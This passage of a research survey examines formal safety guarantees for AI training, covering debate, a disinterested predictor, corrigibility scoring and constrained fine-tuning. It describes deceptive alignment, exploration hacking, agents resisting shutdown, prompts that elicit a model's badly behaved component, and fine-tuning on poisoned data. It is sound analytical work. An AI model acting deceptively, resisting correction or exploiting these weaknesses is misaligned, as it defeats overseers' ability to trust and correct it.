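*Stability* limits this problem. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's chance of being wrong is at most ε, the conclusion's chance of being wrong is at most ρε. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has ρ = 10. A majority vote is more robust. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the majority disappears only if at least a quarter of those positive studies are wrong, so ρ = 4. Rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, so that catching the estimator in a late round outweighs earlier losses.

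Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover that has a stable argument and can answer its parts correctly earns an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does. Against any prover, some estimator of limited size limits the average payoff to about that amount times the share of correct answers. Lying therefore yields a lower expected payoff than honesty. If a true claim has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects it, which is safe but not useful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that machine-checked proofs could handle mathematical claims, many of which are unstable in this sense.

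From these payoffs they derive an asymptotic guarantee about the equilibrium in which the prover commits to a policy first and the estimator gives its best reply. If training comes within ε/ρ^(d+1) of that equilibrium, and the stability and knowledge assumptions each fail on at most that share of questions, the prover answers correctly more than 1 − 5ε of the time.

These conditions are demanding. With six subclaims per round, three rounds, ρ = 4 and ε = 0.01, a guarantee of 95 per cent correct answers requires training to come within about 0.00004 of equilibrium on a payoff scale from −1 to 1, and each assumption may fail on at most one question in 25,600. The estimator needs only polynomially more computation than the prover, but the polynomial is large. In this example, the theorem's limit on the estimator's size is about 10¹⁶ operations for each bit of the question, up to a constant factor.

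An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the authors found and corrected the error.

### Whether debate training converges

The theorem shows that a good estimator exists, but not how to train one. The proof builds the estimator by gradient descent, but every step compares it with the true answers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that this procedure "cannot be run". For ordinary training, Buhl and colleagues offer only what they call weak evidence, which is that known algorithms quickly solve games of this type when every strategy fits in a table. That condition does not hold for language models, and two-player training can also cycle instead of settling. Pfau notes that existing proofs of efficient convergence are for convex losses, and that the field is "pretty far" from the results it would need for neural networks.

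Poor exploration can also keep training from reaching the optimum, because reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that the system tries. Suppose only one counterargument exposes a certain lie, and a debater would use it once in a billion debates. In a million training debates it will almost certainly never appear, and the reward curve will flatten just as it would at a true optimum. A convergence proof that assumes thorough exploration does not cover this case. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* notes that poor exploration could allow harm even if every policy with the highest possible reward is safe. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) provide experimental evidence that developers cannot assume thorough exploration. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to guarantee it and call this a major gap in their argument.

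Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers could tell from the prover's average payoff whether training has succeeded. This works only if the estimator is close to its best reply, because a prover can earn a high payoff by lying to a weak estimator. A useful check would be to train the estimator further while keeping the prover fixed. If the prover's payoff then falls, the pair had not reached equilibrium.

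Experiments so far have mostly tested whether debate helps judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) accounted for judges' prior beliefs and found that debate helped people correct themselves, especially those who began with low confidence. With weaker language models as judges, the effects ranged from significant gains to losses in accuracy. This difference matters because the safety case uses models to imitate human judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports a benefit from training itself, but leaves tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically, the ones debate is meant for, to later work. Better judgements and less reward hacking are encouraging, but neither shows that the debaters are near a global equilibrium, which nobody has shown for trained language models.

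### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Debate rewards an answer for its effect on a judge. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) warn that a system rewarded for its outputs' effects on evaluators may learn to steer people. They propose instead a system that only predicts, which they call Scientist AI. Given a statement and a context, it returns the probability that the statement is true. Its target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that follows from a fixed dataset and a set of starting assumptions (the prior) that favours simple explanations.

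A predictor trained on ordinary text might learn to repeat what people say. To avoid this, the developers would label most text as a record of somebody's claim. The dataset might record that the Flat Earth Society said in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. Whether the Earth does so is a separate variable, which the predictor has to estimate from all the evidence. Users can then ask about the world rather than about what an author would write.

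Training must also ignore the consequences of the predictions. If a predictor publishes a 90 per cent chance of a bank run, the forecast could cause the run and so look accurate. Developers who kept whichever version had the best record in use would then favour self-fulfilling forecasts. Bengio and colleagues rule this out by requiring that the training objective, the updates and the choice of version never depend on the effects of releasing an answer. The predictor may still forecast those effects, and later outcomes may enter the dataset for a new training run as ordinary records.

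The formal version of this rule uses symmetry. If a rearrangement of possible futures leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, training must treat a predictor and its rearranged counterpart alike. Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior has the corresponding symmetry. In their example, a point moves left or right along a line, and the published forecast influences its direction. A predictor with left–right symmetry cannot steer the point to +10 from every position, because any pull towards +10 on one side comes with an equal pull towards −10 on the other. It could still steer the point to zero, because the mirror image leaves zero in place and the rule prevents only steering that breaks a symmetry of the problem.

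### From accuracy to safety

The predictor is trained without a safety constraint, but a guardrail applies when people use it. The system withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by at least a threshold α. If training reaches the posterior exactly, the system is as safe as the posterior would be with the same guardrail.

That may not be safe enough. Suppose each of 1,000 answers raises the log-odds of a disaster by just under 0.01 and the effects add up. The total increase is almost 10, which turns a chance of one in a million into about 2 per cent. Bengio and colleagues therefore separately assume that the whole sequence of permitted answers stays within an acceptable risk.

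Real training stops short of the posterior, so their main theorem covers every stage of training. It groups all possible predictors into narrow bands by their loss, which measures their distance from the posterior. A predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the risk of the harm too far. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random, and let C be the largest factor by which training raises that share. Then

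probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The proof is that the share in each band is at most C × R, so the average over bands is too. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. The hard part is showing that C × R is small.

The argument for R is that serious harm needs many coordinated errors. Suppose the predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would gradually harm 100 users, with 100 critical moments for each. For all this harm to occur, the predictor must wrongly judge the chatbot's reply safe at all 10,000 moments. If 1 per cent of predictors made each error, independently of the others, the share that made all of them would be 10^(−20,000).

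Bengio and colleagues offer this number only as an illustration, and its assumption that the errors are independent is doubtful. One mistaken belief, such as the belief that slow pressure on a user is harmless, could produce all 10,000 errors at once. If 1 per cent of the predictors in a band held that belief, R would be at least 1 per cent. They acknowledge in an appendix that dangerous predictors may not be rare if the harmful errors fall in directions where large changes to the predictor barely affect its loss.

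The argument about C is that training contains no signal that points towards dangerous predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. The rule about consequences makes this plausible, but the theorem assumes a limit on C. Bengio and colleagues argue that even if a network developed goals that differ from its training objective, it would have to make the same rare pattern of errors to do harm.

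Measuring R is also hard. Networks with random weights predict badly, so sampling them reveals almost nothing about the low-loss bands where a useful predictor would lie. Searching for dangerous predictors could show that R is large, but it cannot by itself certify that R is small, as Bengio and colleagues say.

Bengio and colleagues assume convergence, meaning that as training continues, the predictor's answers approach the posterior on nearly all the questions it will face in use. Computing the posterior exactly is generally infeasible, so convergence can't generally be checked by comparing the answers with it. They give requirements for labelling the data but no finished algorithm, and nobody has shown convergence for a trained predictor of this kind.

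They leave several other matters open. The posterior may itself miss a hazard if the data contain too little information about it, and somebody could choose the data or the prior so that honest predictions lead to harm. The guarantee does not cover honest mistakes, misuse, adversarial questions, groups of interacting predictors, or an agent built on top of the predictor. The network might encode information that it cannot express in words. Somebody still has to specify which harm the guardrail should prevent.

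### The objection from safety engineering

LawZero, the nonprofit behind Scientist AI, calls this work a formal safety case in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object to how AI alignment researchers have borrowed that term. In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. They argue that alignment researchers concentrate on whether a finished model is safe to release. Engineers make an aircraft engine safe by reducing its risks throughout development, and a test flight without a crash would not be enough to show that it is safe. An argument assembled at the end can become "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made.

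This criticism applies only partly to the two proposals. Both base their arguments on how developers train the system, and in the debate case training continues during use. Bengio and colleagues also restrict what data the predictor may learn from. But the debate case starts from a pretrained model and does not cover the decisions that shaped it, so Feakins and colleagues' point about early development still applies to it.

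Buhl and colleagues use their sketch to identify missing research, not to justify releasing anything, and they describe the argument as "not strong with current techniques". Paper safety would become a danger if a developer cited the equilibrium theorem without evidence that its own model had reached an equilibrium.

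## The view that no such guarantee can be had

The debate and prediction proposals leave gaps that their designers hope further research will close, but more pessimistic researchers argue that it cannot close some of them. They give three reasons: people cannot write down everything they value, a low training loss does not determine what a network is disposed to pursue, and several theorems appear to rule out any guarantee.

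### Objectives that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a designer who values L attributes of the world but writes an objective that mentions only J of them. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources force trade-offs. A robot then maximises the written objective as far as it can. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise a listed one and score higher, so the state would not be final.

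Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers value ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The written objective counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources to revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, with all four at 5. It then falls to 14.1, with revenue and engagement at 7.07 each and the other two at zero.

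In other cases the loss has no limit. Suppose two projects share a budget of 2, each produces value equal to the natural logarithm of its funding, and the objective counts only the first project's value. With equal funding, the total value is 0. Moving funding from the second project to the first until the second has only 0.01 raises the objective by 0.69 and lowers the total to −3.9. Cutting the second project further, to 0.0001, raises the objective by only another 0.005 but lowers the total by another 4.6.

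Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that unlimited loss requires three conditions. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either unattainable or worse than any given standard, which is typical where returns diminish. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Third, the robot must approach the highest possible score. In an example with two projects, moving money between them would not change the total value if each project's value were simply its funding. If a rule guaranteed the second project at least 0.5 in funding, the total value could not fall below −0.29.

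Such a rule is a constraint in the sense of the standard problem, so constraints still have some use despite the theorem. However, each one protects only the attribute it covers.

This explains an older worry in AI safety, known as the nearest unblocked strategy. When designers forbid a harmful action, a strong optimiser turns to the closest permitted one. A recommender that may not use misleading headlines might use misleading pictures. The ban blocks one way of taking resources from an omitted attribute, but the optimiser still gains from taking them. Requiring a minimum level of well-being would block every way, but someone would have to measure well-being. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues similarly that designers cannot simply prohibit strategies that help with almost any goal, such as self-preservation, because nobody knows how to define them formally.

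The best reply comes from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves, who describe three ways out:

- **Hold the omitted attributes fixed.** Every gain in a suitably written objective is then a real gain. But the robot has to protect things that nobody has listed, which is also the hope behind staying close to a trusted policy.
- **Keep revising the objective.** At each stage the designers list the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, the value gained per unit of resource. In the recommender example, revenue and engagement start out seven times as sensitive as the other two, so the written objective is right at first. Once all four reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the designers should stop.
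- **Do both.** If the robot only ever trades the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one and leaves the rest alone, the process converges to the best attainable state.

Revision works only if the robot wastes no resources, changes the world slowly compared with the pace of the revisions, and does not obstruct them. The designers must also know how much they value each attribute at the margin. If the robot may waste resources, the worst case is so bad that the designers' safest choice is to switch it off immediately.

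A further reply is that the theorem describes optimisation carried to its limit, whereas in language model training a KL penalty stops it well before that. The argument therefore seems strong against optimising a fixed, incomplete objective without restraint, but much weaker against a guarantee for limited optimisation.

### Goals that the loss does not determine

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues argue in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) that even a complete objective would not determine what a trained network pursues. The network may itself search through possible plans and pick the one that scores best by some internal standard. They call such a network a *mesa-optimiser* and its standard the *mesa-objective*. Developers write the training objective but not the mesa-objective. *Inner alignment* is the problem of making the two agree, and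 *outer alignment* is the problem of making the training objective agree with what the developers want.

The argument runs as follows:

1. Training selects a network by its outputs on the training data.
2. Different internal goals can produce the same outputs on that data.
3. A low loss is therefore compatible with any of those goals.
4. In new situations, the goals may lead to different actions.

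Suppose an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. A network that seeks doors and one that seeks red things earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the two networks go to different places.

More informative data does not always help. In another example, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp. But a network that values button presses and one that values light both press the button as often as they can, so training still cannot distinguish between them.

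The convergence theorems for the standard problem cannot distinguish between two networks that have different goals but respond identically to the training prompts. The quantities in the theorems depend only on a network's responses, so both networks have the same Lagrangian and the same multiplier. Even a proof that training had reached the global optimum would determine the policy only on prompts that the training distribution can produce, and would not establish the network's motives.

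Hubinger and colleagues also give reasons to expect a trained network to have the wrong goal. Pursuing a simple substitute for the training objective can take less computation. They draw an analogy with evolution, which selected people for reproduction. Children avoid stubbing their toes without first working out that an injury might slightly reduce their chance of reproducing twenty years later, and many adults choose not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues concede that the conditions under which networks become mesa-optimisers are poorly understood. They worry most about *deceptive alignment*, in which a network does well on the training objective only as a means to some other goal. Such a network might pass a developer's tests for the same reason.

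The strongest reply is that a guarantee need only concern behaviour. If a model responds harmlessly to every prompt it will ever receive, its motives make no practical difference. A Seldonian test limits the rate of harm on the tested distribution regardless of what happens inside the model. Such a test can assess what Hubinger and colleagues call the *behavioural objective*, the goal an observer would infer from behaviour alone.

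This reply is sound, but it covers only situations like those in the test. Suppose a network behaves well until it reads about an event that happened after its training. If no test prompt mentions such an event, a million clean results are no better evidence against this failure than a thousand. Knowing the network's motives would help to predict what it does in such cases. A network with the wrong goal may also fail competently and in the same direction each time, whereas random errors would partly cancel out. The argument does not rule out guarantees about behaviour, but it shows that they depend on how closely use resembles training and testing.

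Developers could instead select networks by their internal workings. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues judged this out of reach, mainly because methods for inspecting networks were too limited.

### Behaviour that training makes rare

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

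P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

Alignment training makes α small. But a prompt changes the weights, because it acts as evidence about which component produced the text. Each sentence typical of P₋ raises the log-odds of P₋ by at least β on average. After about log(1/α)/β such sentences, the two components are equally likely, and a few more make the bad one dominate. Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt of

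[log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4] / β

sentences is enough to bring the model's average behaviour within ε of a level that P₋ never rises above.

If α is one in 100 million, β = 5 and ε = 0.1, five sentences are enough. Making the bad component another million times rarer adds only about three sentences. Drawing 100 responses and keeping the best-behaved one adds about one sentence. In a conversation the attacker needs more text, because the model's own well-behaved replies count as evidence for P₊.

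To test the theory, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 to be disagreeable and used it as a stand-in for P₋. They then fed its sentences to the ordinary chat model, which became disagreeable after about three, close to the theory's estimate. For this kind of behaviour, β was about five times as large in the chat model as in the same model before alignment training. They conjecture that RLHF may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

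The theorem assumes that a model has a component that behaves badly after every prompt and remains distinguishable from the rest, which is a stronger condition than a nonzero chance of harm. It does not apply to a model that gives a harmful response once in a million times, independently of everything before it, because no part of that model keeps behaving badly. No prompt makes harm more likely in such a model. Real models seem to lie somewhere between this case and the mixture the theorem assumes. Users have often broken models' safety training by asking the models to play a malicious character, as would be expected if the models were mixtures of this kind.

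For models that do resemble the mixture, the theorem rules out a guarantee over every possible prompt. It is compatible with a limit on average cost, since the prompts that elicit bad behaviour may be rare. It also does not cover a filter outside the model, and Wolf and colleagues note that a cap on prompt length could serve as a guardrail.

### The cost of agreeing on many objectives

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, treats alignment as a problem of communication. N agents, some human and some AI, exchange messages about M objectives until their estimates of each objective differ by at most ε, with high probability. In the worst case they must exchange a number of bits proportional to at least

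M · N² · log(1/ε).

This holds even if every agent is rational, cooperative and has unlimited computing power. The proof constructs objectives that have nothing in common, so each pair of agents has to settle each one separately.

For one person and one AI system with 100 objectives and ε = 0.01, the expression gives about 2,700 bits (up to a constant factor), or a short paragraph of text. The number of bits becomes prohibitive only if M is astronomically large, for instance with a separate objective for every possible state of the world. Human values also overlap, so agreement on one objective should help with others, but the worst case excludes this.

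Nayebi also proves that the agents always reach agreement, so the result concerns how much they must communicate to get there. But the number of messages in this proof grows with D, the number of states a task can be in. A task described by 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ states. In a later summary, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi calls D the bigger concern in practice and recommends a small set of objectives, tested mainly in the situations that matter most for safety. That advice suits the constrained approach, which usually has only a few constraints.

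### Whether safe policies have measure zero

The most sweeping claim comes from Yao (2025), who argues in *The Alignment Trap* that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. According to one supporting theorem, safe policies have measure zero among all possible settings of a network's weights, so weights picked at random would have no chance of being safe. To prove this, Yao defines a safety margin that varies continuously with the weights and counts a policy as safe if its margin is at least ε. Yao then argues that an arbitrarily small change to any safe policy can push its margin below ε.

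This step fails for any policy that is safe by a positive margin. If the margin is 2ε, continuity implies that every sufficiently small change to the policy leaves the margin above ε, so nearby policies are all safe and together have positive volume. This is consistent with Yao's own experiment, in which 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen linear policies (0.372 per cent) met a hazard limit of 1 per cent.

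Measure zero would also matter less than it seems to, because training follows slopes rather than picking weights at random. For example, minimising (θ − 3)² subject to θ ≤ 1 has a single solution, θ = 1, which has measure zero, yet standard methods converge to it.

Another of Yao's theorems is that checking a policy's safety is coNP-complete, so it has no known efficient general method. The proof applies to tolerances below 2^(−m) for inputs of m bits, where not even one possible input may fail. Yao argues that a realistic requirement for complex systems, such as one failure in a billion, falls in this range. But the range shrinks as inputs get longer, and one in a billion lies outside it for inputs of 30 bits or more. About three billion random tests without a failure would then certify that rate with 95 per cent confidence. Running them would be very expensive, but that is a different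 kind of difficulty from the one the theorem describes.

A third theorem assumes that exactly one possible behaviour is safe. With four-bit inputs and yes-or-no outputs, there are 65,536 possible behaviours, so one in 65,536 is safe. If only half of the 16 inputs mattered for safety, one in 256 would be safe.

One of Yao's more modest points does apply to real models. A system needs at least about a million independent cases to learn from experience about a disaster that happens once in a million cases.

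An undecidability theorem has similar limits. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves that no procedure can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever misbehave, because such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, the undecidable question of whether a given program ever stops. But developers only need to know whether one system will misbehave over a limited period.

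### Ranking safety above the task

In the same paper, Nayebi proposes making an agent *corrigible*, meaning that it accepts correction, instead of trying to give it all human values. Soares and colleagues set out five conditions for corrigibility in 2015. The agent must shut down when asked, not stop people from pressing the off button, not press the button itself, build only successors that also shut down when asked, and otherwise do its task.

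Nayebi first proves that maximising a single reward cannot secure all five conditions in every environment where the agent could, among other things, replace its reward with a larger constant. The proposed agent therefore has five scores, in order of priority:

1. **Deference:** +1 for waiting for human approval, −1 for acting without it or shutting itself down.
2. **Switch access:** a penalty for changing the predicted chance that the off switch works.
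3. **Truthfulness:** +1 if everything it says is true, −1 otherwise.
4. **Reversibility:** a penalty for changing how well a range of other goals could be achieved.
5. **Task:** the ordinary reward, whose size never exceeds a bound B.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of scores, with weights chosen so that no gain on lower-ranked scores can outweigh a violation of a higher-ranked one. Suppose B = 1 and the smallest penalty for an irreversible step is 0.1. Weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 then satisfy Nayebi's conditions. A lie loses 44 points, while the two scores below truthfulness can gain at most 23. Acting without approval loses 68 points and can gain at most 67.

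In a game of one round, every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and avoids irreversible steps. Within those limits, it does the task as well as possible. If the scores are learned imperfectly or the agent plans imperfectly, the chance of a violation grows at most in proportion to those errors. The task reward has a known maximum, so helpfulness can never outweigh a violation, as it can under an ordinary fixed penalty. Although the weighted sum is still a single number, the design avoids the earlier impossibility result because it scores deference and honesty directly and the agent in this game cannot rewrite its scores.

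The guarantee for many rounds is much weaker. It requires each safety gap to exceed 2Sγ/(1 − γ), where S is the sum of the first four weights plus B times the fifth, and γ is the *discount factor*, the value of a reward one round later relative to the same reward now. The gap for reversibility is at most the fourth weight, and S is more than four times that weight, so γ must be below 1/9. An outcome three rounds away then counts for less than 1/700 as much as an immediate one. The bound on violations also grows exponentially with the number of rounds. At γ = 0.1, the bound multiplies the errors by about 1.1 billion over ten rounds. The theorem is therefore not useful for agents that work through long tasks.

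In the comments on Nayebi's summary, a reader doubted that an agent uncertain about the future would ever look beyond its first priority. Nayebi replied that the four safety scores each measure a single step, so the agent has no reason to trade them against later events. The reader accepted this but said the challenge is to make a real AI system short-sighted in this way. This is the problem of inner alignment again, because the theorem assumes an agent that nearly maximises the scores it was given.

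Nayebi presents the framework as the first implementable one with such guarantees. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) had already constructed agents that meet all five conditions. It also describes an agent that provably meets them and is still less corrigible than people would like, so the list of conditions is incomplete.

### Limiting optimisation itself

Maier and colleagues conclude that if developers can neither write a complete objective nor ensure that training satisfies it, they should limit how hard they optimise. They divide a trained model's shortfall into three errors, which arise because the network cannot represent the ideal policy, the training data differ from the world, and the algorithm stops before it reaches the best available weights. In practice, none of these errors is zero, so no model fully satisfies its objective.

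As with heavy-tailed reward errors, the effect of strong optimisation then depends on how common extreme values are in the gap between the written objective and the true goal. If they are sufficiently more common there than in the goal itself, further optimisation eventually makes the outcome worse. Nobody can measure this gap for human preferences, so nobody can predict the turning point. Maier and colleagues therefore recommend stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting what the network can represent.

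Parts of this case are weak. Small errors may be harmless, and a model that falls short of its optimum also does not reach the extremes where the damage is greatest. The results about extreme values hold for particular families of distributions. Maier and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that the harmful case is a plausible default.

The recommendation is also hard to follow in practice, because nobody can tell how early is early enough without knowing where the turning point is. Limits on how far a policy can depart from a trusted one avoid this problem, because they apply wherever the turning point is.

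## Does meeting the written constraint make harm rare?

Harm may be common even if the trained model meets its constraint. Developers may have limited the wrong quantity, such as an average that hides bad cases, or measured harm with a scorer that misses some of it.

### Why a limit on the average allows bad cases

Fine-tuning a safe model for a new task often makes it less safe. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) measures how much the model degrades on each of a set of safety examples and proves that limiting the average degradation does not keep bad cases below a chosen rate.

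A model can meet a limit on average degradation even if some examples degrade unacceptably. Let μ be the limit and t the largest acceptable degradation for one example. If a share α of the examples degrades by slightly more than t and the rest do not degrade at all, the average is slightly more than αt, which can still be below μ if αt is less than μ. For instance, take μ = 0.06 and t = 1. If 5 per cent of examples degrade by 1.1, which is unacceptable, and the rest by 0, the average is 0.055, which is within the limit.

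The same limit can also be too strict. If every example degraded by 0.07, the model would fail, although no example came near 1.

A limit on the average gives some protection when the quantity is never negative. By Markov's inequality, the share of examples above t is at most the average divided by t, so an average of 0.06 means at most 6 per cent of examples exceed 1. This protection disappears if costs can be negative, as they can in Safe RLHF. If 90 per cent of responses have a cost of 1 and the other 10 per cent have a cost of −9, the average is 0.

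Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this problem "safety compensation". They found it in the Alpaca-7B model that Dai and colleagues trained with Safe RLHF and released. The model's responses to test prompts had an average cost of −12.50, far below zero, yet the cost model scored 9.4 per cent of them as unsafe.

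### Rectified policy optimisation

As a remedy, Peng and colleagues propose replacing each cost c with max(c, 0) before averaging. If one response costs −10 and another costs 5, the ordinary average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero. The rectified average is 2.5, because the very safe response no longer offsets the unsafe one. A rectified average can be zero only if every response is safe.

Their algorithm, RePO, repeats three steps:

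1. The model answers a batch of prompts, and the cost model sorts the responses into safe (c ≤ 0) and unsafe.
2. Safe responses count only for their reward. Unsafe ones count for (r − λc)/(1 + λ), so the model learns to avoid them.
3. The penalty λ rises in proportion to the batch's rectified average, up to a fixed cap.

Unlike the multiplier in Safe RLHF, λ never falls. Peng and colleagues do not rely on duality, because requiring every response to be safe may well violate Slater's condition. Without the cap, λ would rise for ever, since a language model gives every response some probability, including unsafe ones. With the cap, the method becomes a fixed penalty on the rectified cost, so it can be used only to seek a low average rectified cost. A low average is still useful because, by Markov's inequality, an average of 0.01 means that at most 1 per cent of responses have a cost above 1.

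The table shows the results for two starting models.

| Starting model | Further training | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 6.24 | 44% | 24% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | none | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
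| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

On Alpaca-7B, RePO and Safe RLHF reached similar average costs, but RePO left less than half as many responses that the cost model classified as unsafe. RePO also raised the average reward slightly, while Safe RLHF lowered it. The Llama comparison is fairer because Peng and colleagues trained both versions themselves.

In another experiment, which isolates the problem better, they started from a model that already met the average limit even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer, but training with the rectified cost steadily reduced the number of unsafe responses.

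### Limiting the rate of violations

Entesari and Fazlyab limit the rate of bad cases directly. Each of their safety examples pairs a prompt with a safe response, and the degradation Δ measures how far that response's log-probability has fallen since fine-tuning began. A Δ of 0.1 means the response has become about 10 per cent less likely. Their chance constraint allows Δ to exceed 0.1 on at most 5 per cent of examples.

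Training cannot use this constraint as it stands. An example either exceeds 0.1 or does not, so a small change in the weights usually leaves the count the same, and the slope is zero. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace the count with a ramp that is never below it:

max(1 + b(Δ − 0.1), 0).

If the average of the ramp is at most 0.05, the share of violations is also at most 0.05. The paper sets b = 10, which simplifies the formula to 10 × max(Δ, 0), so the constraint it actually imposes is that the average of max(Δ, 0) must not exceed 0.005. This is a rectified average, as in RePO, and the guarantee about the violation rate again follows from Markov's inequality.

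The constraint is stricter than a limit on the rate alone. A degradation of 1.1 uses up as much of the allowance as eleven degradations of 0.1, so the model with 5 per cent of its examples at 1.1 would fail the constraint by a wide margin. But a model that degraded by only 0.01 on every example would also fail.

To stay within the limit, they correct each training step. Let L be the loss on the new task, and let g be the ramp's average minus 0.05, so that the constraint is g ≤ 0. Ordinary training moves the weights in the direction −∇L. The corrected direction is

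d = −∇L − λ∇g, where λ = max(0, (κg − ∇g·∇L)/‖∇g‖²).

The constant κ determines how much of the remaining room a single step may use. If the ordinary step would not raise g too fast, λ is zero and the step is unchanged. Otherwise, the correction is the smallest that keeps the step within bounds. For example, if there are two weights, the ordinary direction is (1, 0), the slope of g is (1, 1) and the model is exactly at the limit, then λ = 0.5 and the corrected direction is (0.5, −0.5). To a first approximation, g stays the same and the task loss falls at half the original rate.

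If training uses exact slopes and infinitely small steps, a model that starts within the limit never leaves it. This guarantee applies to the network's actual weights and does not need convexity, but it doesn't ensure that the model reaches the best attainable performance. Real training estimates the slopes from small batches, and the noise in these estimates can push the model over the limit. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest a safety buffer to make this less likely.

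They tested the method on Qwen 3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters and on Llama 3.1 8B. They first trained each model on safe responses, then fine-tuned it on task data they had poisoned so that half the examples were harmful questions with harmful answers. A moderation classifier then judged each model's responses to 700 harmful prompts. The table gives the results when the task was school mathematics problems.

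| Model | Harmful responses before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | After constrained fine-tuning | Accuracy before | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 35% | 64% | 36% | 17% | 63% | 27% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 55% | 68% | 55% | 25% | 30% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79% | 89% | 79% | 18% | 36% | 27% |

The constrained models were about as harmful as before fine-tuning, which is what the constraint required. The constraint also removed most of the smaller Qwen model's improvement in mathematics. On two easier tasks, classifying film reviews and news stories, it reduced accuracy by at most about five percentage points. When the harmful share of the review data rose from 5 to 50 per cent, the smaller Qwen model's rate of harmful responses rose from 31 to 34 per cent with the constraint and from 43 to 55 per cent under ordinary fine-tuning.

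Harmful responses were still common. The constraint only prevents the model from getting worse than its starting point, and the starting models responded harmfully to 35 to 79 per cent of prompts. The initial training on safe responses had raised the harmful rate for two of the three models, in Llama's case from 55 to 79 per cent. Making a fixed set of safe responses more likely evidently does not ensure that the model's own responses are safe. Entesari and Fazlyab leave a constraint on the model's own responses to future work.

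The results also provide little evidence on whether a chance constraint works better than an average one, because none of the seven rival methods in the main comparison simply limits average degradation. For the larger Qwen model, the worst cases got somewhat worse. The harm score that only a tenth of prompts exceeded rose from 0.78 to between 0.82 and 0.86, depending on the task.

### Fixed penalties and whole distributions

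Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, keep the average but replace the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty, λ × max(E[c] − τ, 0), which applies only when the average exceeds the limit τ. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under this penalty exceeds the limit by at most R/λ. The proof is short. Breaking the limit can gain at most R in reward compared with the best policy that meets it, and a larger violation would cost more than that. (If rewards can be as low as −R, the bound is 2R/λ.)

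Pandit and colleagues set the average cost to zero if it is negative, whereas RePO does this for each response's cost. If two responses had costs of −10 and 5, the penalty of Pandit and colleagues would be zero. RePO would still penalise the second response. Pandit and colleagues avoid this problem by using a cost model whose scores run from 0 to 1, so no response can have a negative cost that offsets another's. If the average is 0.01, at most 2 per cent of responses can score above 0.5. They rejected a separate limit for every response because it would make training brittle.

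Chittepu and colleagues compare whole distributions of cost in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*. Their ideal requirement is first-order stochastic dominance, which means the trained model must be no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given level of cost. This would rule out any increase in severe harms, however much the average improved.

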